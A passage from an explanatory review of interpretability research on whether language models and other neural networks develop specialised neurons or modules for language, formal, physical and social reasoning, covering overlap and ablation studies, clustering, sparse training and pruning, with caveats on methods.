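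For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons kept for both tasks divided by the number kept for at least one.

### Overlap and ablation

The average overlap was 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. All six models showed this difference. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

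The separation also has limits. An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks share about 23 per cent of the neurons on each list, so even tasks in the same domain have mostly different key neurons. An overlap of 3.0 per cent is low, but two randomly chosen lists would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent.

For the ablation test, Han and colleagues took the key neurons for one task and changed their activity while the model worked on another. Each neuron received the activity it would have had on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The results varied considerably between domains:

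| | Language | Formal | Physical | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap within the domain | 9.9% | 14.2% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Overlap with other domains | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Loss on the domain's tasks from ablating its own neurons | 20.4 points | 32.0 points | 16.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Loss on other domains' tasks from ablating its neurons | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
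| Loss on the domain's tasks from ablating other domains' neurons | 0.4 points | 1.9 points | 4.2 points | 3.7 points |

Language is the clearest case of separation. Ablating language neurons harmed language tasks and almost nothing else, and ablating other neurons barely affected language tasks. Physical reasoning was less separate. For social reasoning, the ablation differences were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

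The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 comparisons within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

### Similar prompts and hidden shared work

Tasks in the same domain often have similar wording, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. To test whether similar wording explained the overlap, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, while the grouping by neurons scored 0.78. Sharing a domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the effect was much smaller with the best measure of sentence meaning (0.14) than with the three simpler measures (0.38 to 0.47).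 Similar prompts therefore seem to explain some of the overlap.

These checks compared the prompts but not the answers. The arithmetic tasks all have numerical answers, and the researchers measured activity just before the answer. Some of the shared neurons might therefore promote numerical outputs in general instead of doing arithmetic.

Attribution patching can also miss neurons that several domains share. A neuron with the same activity on both prompts scores zero, however much the task depends on it. With the prompts "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", this could exclude neurons that recognise an addition or represent the 86. The main ablation test has a related weakness that could make the domains look more separate than they are. Replacing a grammar neuron's activity during a physical task may change very little, because the two physical prompts have similar grammar.

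Han and colleagues partly addressed the weakness in the ablation test by setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Performance still fell more within domains than across them, so the specialisation does not depend on their main method. But the losses were much smaller. In formal reasoning, for example, performance fell by 32.9 points with the main method, 8.0 with average activity and 6.2 with zeros. The main method removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Without that push, the model could still solve most of the problems.

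### Why the top 0.1 per cent matters

Comparing only the most important neurons can make a network look more modular than it is. Suppose a network has a million neurons, and each of two tasks relies on 1,000 neurons of its own, with an effect of 1 unit each. Both tasks also rely on 99,000 shared neurons, with an effect of 0.1 units each. The top 0.1 per cent of neurons for the two tasks would not overlap at all, yet the shared neurons would provide 91 per cent of the total effect on each task.

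Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with longer and shorter lists. The overlaps below are averages over all six models, while the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons on each list | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
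| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The domains remained significantly different at every list length, but as the lists grew longer, the overlap within domains fell from 4.3 times the overlap across domains to 1.4 times. Han and colleagues point out that longer lists overlap more by chance, but this explains little of the change. Random lists containing 5 per cent of the neurons would overlap by about 2.6 per cent, and subtracting that from both overlaps raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5.

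Extending the ablation from the top 0.1 per cent of neurons to the top 5 per cent raised the loss by about 25 points within domains and 15 points across them. The most influential neurons are therefore fairly specialised, while many of those ranked lower contribute to several domains. The 0.1 per cent result alone is weak evidence of how modular the whole network is.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for specialised groups of neurons without choosing the tasks first. They identified the most influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for each of ten million prompts, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. They counted a group as explaining part of a prediction if, in at least one layer, the prediction changed substantially when they removed the group but not when they kept it and removed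 nearly all the other feed-forward neurons. After "an", one group of six neurons makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel.

Groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. An AI model classified about 42 per cent of the groups as handling common phrases and only about 4 per cent as handling retrieval or computation. This suggests that most groups were much narrower than a domain such as social reasoning. The method can miss groups, so the true share of prompts may be higher than 10.3 per cent, but most predictions still have no such explanation.

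### Studies that found looser organisation

In an earlier paper, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) found specialisation for language but mixed results for reasoning. They borrowed a method from brain imaging that compares activity in two conditions. To find language units, for example, they looked for units that responded more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. In all ten models tested, ablating the top 1 per cent of these units severely damaged language, while ablating random units had little effect.

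The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic problems, and for social inference units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating these units had the expected effect in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four for social inference.

The results for language are also less clear than they appear. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand any task presented in words, so their test could not separate language from reasoning. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out that some neurons have activity up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and that a method based on differences in activity is likely to select them. Setting these neurons to zero could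 damage the whole model even if they are not specific to language.

A follow-up suggests that this way of choosing units works poorly for reasoning. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the selected units did no more harm than ablating random ones, and the "mathematical" units mattered more for social reasoning than the "social" units did. Han and colleagues may have found clearer separation because they chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also reports relatively weak social specialisation, in a model trained with an added objective for arranging its units in space.

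For each of ten tasks in five models, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance, instead of choosing a fixed share of the network. The sets for different tasks in grammar and word use had a median overlap of 0.15 with each other and 0.11 with the sets for reasoning and factual tasks. By this measure, there was no unified language module, but there was some separation, because each set performed other tasks of its own kind better than tasks of the other kind. The connections ran between whole feed-forward layers and attention heads, so the analysis could not detect whether tasks used different neurons within the same layer. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues found more sharing within grammar.

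Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found that skills were spread more widely across the network. They used an AI model to label the skills needed for 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They then pruned three Llama-based models separately for each set, recorded which parts kept the most weights, and grouped parts associated with similar skills. The groups had different mixtures of skills. But the skills, when grouped by the parts they relied on, did not match standard categories such as memory, language and social cognition.

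They also tested whether the groups were useful for training. Training only the parts associated with the relevant skills changed the weights more than training the same number of random parts did, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training every part worked best.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Han and colleagues. Bhandari and colleagues treat a whole block of weights as a "module", such as one of the large matrices in a feed-forward layer. In the six larger models, the key neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers. A block could therefore contain separate neurons for several skills and still look unspecialised.

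### Networks of features

Other researchers have mapped features or neurons across whole models. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, extracted 16,384 features per layer from two small Gemma 3 models and linked features that were active together. The networks had communities and highly connected hubs, much like networks in the cortex. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) groups features by function and reports that the groups are partly the same across models.

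*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups neurons instead of features. Programming, mathematics and writing formed separate groups whether the method produced 10, 15 or 20 in total. Linguistics and translation often formed a hub connecting other groups, which suggests that the groups depended on shared processing.

Groups of features that are active together can reflect the structure of the text rather than modules in the network. For example, features for football and features for scores will often be active together because the words appear in the same articles, even if the model processes them separately.

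Parts of a model can also specialise by stage of processing rather than by subject. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, found that attention heads in the middle layers combined information, while those in early and late layers mostly carried duplicate information. Ablating the middle heads did much more damage. This kind of specialisation does not give mathematics and social reasoning separate parts of the model.

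### Did the structure of the text cause the specialisation?

The results fit the idea that separable data lead to specialised neurons, but they do not test it, because all these researchers studied finished models and none varied the training data. AlKhamissi and colleagues list the effect of training data as an open question. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern of overlaps across six models, but all six were trained on broad collections of text. We therefore can't tell from this similarity which property of the text mattered, or whether the text mattered more than the architecture.

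Han and colleagues also examined GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It got both answers right for 77 per cent of the language pairs, but for only 3 per cent of the formal pairs, 5 per cent of the physical ones and 9 per cent of the social ones. Guessing would give 25 per cent. GPT-2 did worse than chance on the three kinds of reasoning because it tended to choose the same answer for both prompts in a pair. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

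This is good evidence that the prompts and the method do not automatically produce the four domains. It also fits the researchers' view that separate reasoning neurons appear only in models that can do the reasoning. But GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, was trained on different text, and was not further trained to follow instructions. Any of these differences could explain the result. Following one large model through training would be more informative because it would show whether its neurons separated as it learned each kind of task.

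To test the effect of the training text, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on different datasets. One dataset could always keep arithmetic and social situations in separate documents. Another could often put them in the same document, with the total amount of each unchanged.

The second version matters for Han and colleagues' explanation of the specialisation. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of people's motives and some knowledge of physics at once. If the same neurons handled all of these, the computations could interfere with one another, and learning one could damage another. This is plausible, but Han and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary text requires several kinds of reasoning at once, or test whether sharing neurons would cause such interference. Shilov and colleagues suggest that small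 groups of neurons may be worthwhile for frequent computations that need exact answers, but they did not test this either.

### Is pressure to save energy necessary?

Neurons in the brain use a lot of energy, so using only a few of them for each task saves energy. Han and colleagues point out that a language model is not under this pressure. Its training objective does not penalise the number of active neurons, and running the model takes no more energy when more neurons are active. They conclude that specialisation does not require the metabolic pressure that brains face.

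That conclusion is reasonable if it refers only to metabolism. It doesn't follow that specialisation arises from task performance alone, because other parts of training can act like a penalty. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, much like an L2 penalty. The activation function can also matter, since many neurons in language models can have large positive outputs but only small negative ones.

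A small example shows how the two might work together. Suppose a layer has to pass on two quantities, $x$ and $y$, which are never negative. With one neuron for each quantity and weights of 1, the squares of the incoming and outgoing weights add up to 4. If the neurons are linear, a mixed pair carrying $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$ has the same total. But a ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, so it loses the difference whenever $y$ is larger than $x$. The mixed layer then needs a third neuron for $(y-x)/\sqrt2$, which raises the total to 6. Weight decay would now favour separate neurons, even though nothing penalises activity directly. (An adjustable threshold could remove the need for the third neuron.)

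This example only shows that such a pressure is possible. Language models are much more complicated, and most use smoother functions than ReLU. In the noise experiments by Qian, Liang and Fiete, an L2 penalty on weights left small networks mixed, so weight decay may be too weak to produce separate neurons by itself. But in the recurrent networks trained on 20 cognitive tasks, the activation function strongly affected whether neurons formed clusters.

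The energy theory of Dorrell and colleagues assumes a direct penalty on activity, so results from language models trained without one do not contradict it. Neurons in those models may have specialised for another reason, such as interference, or because weight decay and the activation function had an effect similar to that of the penalty. Researchers could test this by training language models that differ only in their activation function or in whether they use weight decay, then comparing how specialised their neurons are once the models perform equally well.

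## What this means for interpreting networks trained on different data

A modular network could be easier to interpret in three measurable ways. It may have fewer parts and interactions to study, each part may make sense on its own, and an explanation worked out on some inputs may correctly predict what the network does on new ones. A network can have one of these advantages without the others.

A made-up example shows how much work modules could save. In a network of 10,000 units where any two might interact, a researcher has about 50 million pairs to check. If the units fall into ten completely isolated groups of 1,000, only the roughly 5 million pairs within groups matter. But if 5 per cent of the 45 million pairs between groups also matter, they add 2.25 million pairs and increase the work by almost half, even if the researcher already knows which ones to check.

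### Training networks to form clusters

One direct test is to force a network to be modular and see whether it becomes easier to study. In 2024, Golechha and colleagues trained small image classifiers with an added reward for keeping a layer's weights inside four clusters. The share of the weight that connects neurons in the same cluster reached 0.99, compared with 0.25 by chance, and the networks performed about as well as ordinary ones.

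The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each class, the part of the network needed to recognise it. They removed connections that did not contribute and counted the remaining parameters. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the clustered one. On handwritten digits, the average difference was about 38 per cent, ranging from 8 to 68 per cent depending on the digit.

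Part of this difference may come from measuring circuit size by the number of parameters. A layer with four isolated clusters has lost about three-quarters of its connections, so a circuit that passes through it will tend to contain fewer connections, even if the class depends on just as many neurons.

It is also doubtful that the clusters had distinct functions. Golechha and colleagues tested this by switching off one cluster at a time, then all but one. An early version of their 2025 paper reported that clusters specialised in particular classes. For example, the network could recognise trucks using one cluster alone, but not without that cluster. The latest version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), changes the conclusion by adding a comparison with ordinary networks, where groups of neurons also specialised in classes.

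The conclusion about language models also changed. The early version reported that about 30 per cent of examples depended on all four clusters in an ordinary GPT-2, compared with about 1 per cent in a clustered one. According to the latest version, one cluster usually can't handle an example alone in either kind of model. Gemma, another language model, showed hardly any specialisation on chemistry problems, with or without clustering.

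This may be because the researchers divided each layer into consecutive blocks of equal size, and nothing in the training tied a block to a class or subject. Clustering therefore left fewer connections to examine but did not give the clusters separate functions.

### Modules in a navigation network

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Anna Soligo, Pietro Ferraro and David Boyle did get modules with recognisable functions. They trained small networks by trial and error to move an agent around a grid. In one task the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and in another it had to go to the correct one of two keys. Training penalised longer connections more heavily.

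To find the modules automatically, the researchers started with groups of strongly connected neurons and merged neighbouring groups as long as this improved the division. A good division had to match groups of neurons whose activity rose and fell together. Its modules also had to be isolated, which they measured for a module $C$ as

$$I(C)=\frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}}+W_{\text{ext}}},$$

where $W_{\text{int}}$ is the total absolute weight inside the module and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the total weight that links it to the rest of the network.

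They then disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to a large negative number. In a three-dimensional version of the obstacle task, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In the key task, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. Agents in the obstacle tasks reached the goal less often with a module disabled, but their remaining moves were no more likely to end in failure. The other modules could therefore still make sensible decisions alone, which is good evidence that a researcher could study them separately.

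By the time modules appeared, the agents' success rate was 11 to 13 per cent lower in the obstacle tasks and less than 1 per cent lower in the key task. The networks also had 89 to 97 per cent fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty, so they would have been easier to examine even without modules.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that sparseness can make a network easier to interpret even without separate modules. A network trained to play Pong developed only one module, but it was sparse enough for the researchers to see strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, and the agent relied on this, so a different opponent could defeat it. When Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle removed that input and retrained the agent, it played only slightly worse.

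### Sparse weights in language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and enforced sparseness by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as ending a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

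The quotation-mark circuit is simple enough to describe completely. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Other circuits were less isolated. The one that tracks how deeply lists are nested uses 6 channels, but these have 283 connections, and some components that the researchers left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task.

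The explanation of the nested-list circuit correctly predicted what the model would do on new inputs. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the weights sparser without enlarging the model also worsens its predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

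A small circuit can also misrepresent how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with simple English sentences and counted neurons and channels instead of connections. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on a third. Drori then used the same method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". With about 30 nodes, the circuit was more than 95 per cent accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned the task.

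In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. The full model was right 89 per cent of the time on such sentences and 81 per cent when both names had the same gender, but many of the circuits gave almost no probability to the correct word when the genders matched. These circuits apparently chose the pronoun that didn't match the second name, which is correct only when the genders differ. Drori blames the method of finding circuits, not sparse training itself.

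### Sparse training and later pruning

Deleting weights from a finished network takes much less compute than training a sparse one, but it may not bring the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 per cent of an image classifier's weights and then retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights were more modular: the difference between the network's normalised cut and that of its shuffled versions rose from 0.27 to 0.54. But the circuit for an average class grew slightly, from 15.0 to 15.8 per cent of the network's 74,160 nodes, and circuits for different classes overlapped as much as before.

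The pruned circuits contained about a third as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The parameter counts for clustered networks are hard to interpret for the same reason. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise the computation around them, whereas pruning deletes connections from a computation already organised differently. Nobody has tested this by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

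### Isolating one skill

If a broadly trained network kept each skill in its own module, someone interested in one skill could study that module and ignore the rest. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether they could isolate skills this way. They trained small networks to compute whether the number of ones at certain positions in a binary string was odd or even. Extra digits specified which positions counted, and harder problems combined the positions from several easier ones.

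One set of networks learned two families of these problems, which used different positions. The researchers removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore performance on one family's combined problem with a little retraining. They could often still recover some ability on the other family. The skills overlapped to different degrees in different networks, and in some they separated cleanly. A penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, applied while the network was trained only on the wanted problem, made the separation much more reliable.

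Michaud and colleagues then tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to one that predicts only Python code. After some retraining, a model with parts removed at random did about as well as one without the parts estimated to affect Python least. This suggests that the model has no compact set of Python neurons, although retraining could have repaired the damage in both cases. Han and colleagues found specialised neurons in larger models, but they studied much narrower tasks and looked mainly at the most influential neurons, so the two results are compatible.

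A new network can't always learn a narrow skill by training on that skill alone. One experiment used four simple problems, each with four relevant digits, and a harder one that combined all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five problems, 27 learned the hard one, but none of the 40 trained only on the hard problem did, even after two billion examples. Learning the simple problems probably gives a network steps it can combine. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and that many narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars, don't need such broad training.

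### Comparing training distributions

No experiment described so far has trained the same network on different kinds of data and measured how hard it was to interpret each time. The predictions below therefore combine results from quite different networks:

| Training data | Neurons | Subspaces | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations of factors | One factor each, if activity is costly and can't be negative | Separable | Proof for the best linear network, with support from small nonlinear ones |
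| Some extreme combinations missing | Mixed, if enough are missing | Probably still separable | Strong for neurons in the same networks, indirect for subspaces |
| One narrow task | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Weak, from a few dissimilar examples |
| Broad natural data | Partly specialised, with many shared | Some properties separable | Fairly good as a description, weak on the cause |
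| Changing goals with shared subtasks | Modular in evolved circuits | Unknown | Moderate for evolution, weak for gradient descent |

The first two predictions come from the theory of range independence. Dorrell and colleagues also show that its main result holds for other penalties on activity and for variables with several dimensions, such as angles. In their linear networks, neurons tended to be more mixed the further the data were from meeting the condition. Without the theory's constraints, a full set of combinations does not guarantee separate neurons.

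It may still be possible to separate a network into its functions when some combinations are missing from its training data. In the theory, every variable can still be read from the network's activity, even if no neuron represents it alone. But finding the directions that represent each variable takes more knowledge than inspecting neurons. Saha and colleagues' method can confirm that two functions have separate subspaces, but researchers must already know which functions to look for.

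Missing combinations also make it harder to predict what a network will do on new inputs. The Pong agent never played against an opponent that ignored the ball, so nothing in training discouraged it from relying on the opponent's position. Drori's pronoun model handled names of the same gender fairly well, but the sentences used to study it included no such names, and the resulting explanation was often wrong about them. Researchers therefore need varied combinations both in the training data and in the data they use to explain the network.

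A narrow task can leave fewer functions to explain without making the network's parts meaningful. Golechha and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network solved the task even when its clusters were completely isolated from each other, and it apparently used the same algorithm as an ordinary network. Kumar and colleagues' tangled skull network had an even narrower task.

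Networks trained on broad natural data are hard to interpret mainly because they have so many shared parts. An explanation that covered only the top neurons in Han and colleagues' language models would be short but incomplete, because many weaker neurons serve several domains. Subspaces can separate some broad properties, but not necessarily the processing behind them.

If changing goals also produced modules under gradient descent, a researcher could keep the explanation of every module that stayed the same after the goal switched, such as the left and right modules in the retina task. A non-modular network might need a new explanation after each switch.

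### Reasons not to rely on modules

Modules may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, and different methods can find different ones. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* reports little agreement between grouping neurons by what they respond to and grouping them by what they affect. People can also easily invent a meaning for a group after seeing what it does. Golechha and colleagues noticed that a cluster that helped recognise ships also helped recognise aeroplanes and birds, and remarked that all three have a pointed front. They offered this only as an idea for future work, and the cluster might respond to something else, such as a blue background.

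Some sharing also seems to be necessary. In the navigation networks, the later layers separated first, while the modules still shared inputs in the first layer. Even under the strongest penalty, both modules in the key task used the input that identified the correct key, because neither could choose a direction without it. In the obstacle tasks, the modules separated completely, but the networks gave increasing weight to information about the goal relative to information about the obstacles. Forcing the modules apart could therefore simplify a network partly by making it stop using important information.

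Modules that specialise can still depend on one another, as Rossigneux and Haroun found in networks where all the groups in a layer stayed active during training. Describing the images each group responds to most would not explain how it depends on the others.

Finally, weak links between modules can matter more than their size suggests. The 2025 clustering measure squares the weights, so these links barely affect the score. With four equal clusters, three-quarters of the possible connections run between clusters. If each of those were 6 per cent as strong as a connection within a cluster, the score would still be 0.99, but the connections between clusters would make up about 15 per cent of the total absolute weight.

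The strength of a link is a poor guide to its importance. A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpreting neural networks, reports that helpful and harmful connections in a language model occur at every strength, so studying only the strongest ones can miss important circuits. Removing a link and measuring the effect is better, but an average can hide rare effects. If a link changes the answer on one input in 1,000, removing it changes average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A researcher could easily dismiss such a link as noise, explain each module correctly, and still be wrong about what the network does on those inputs.
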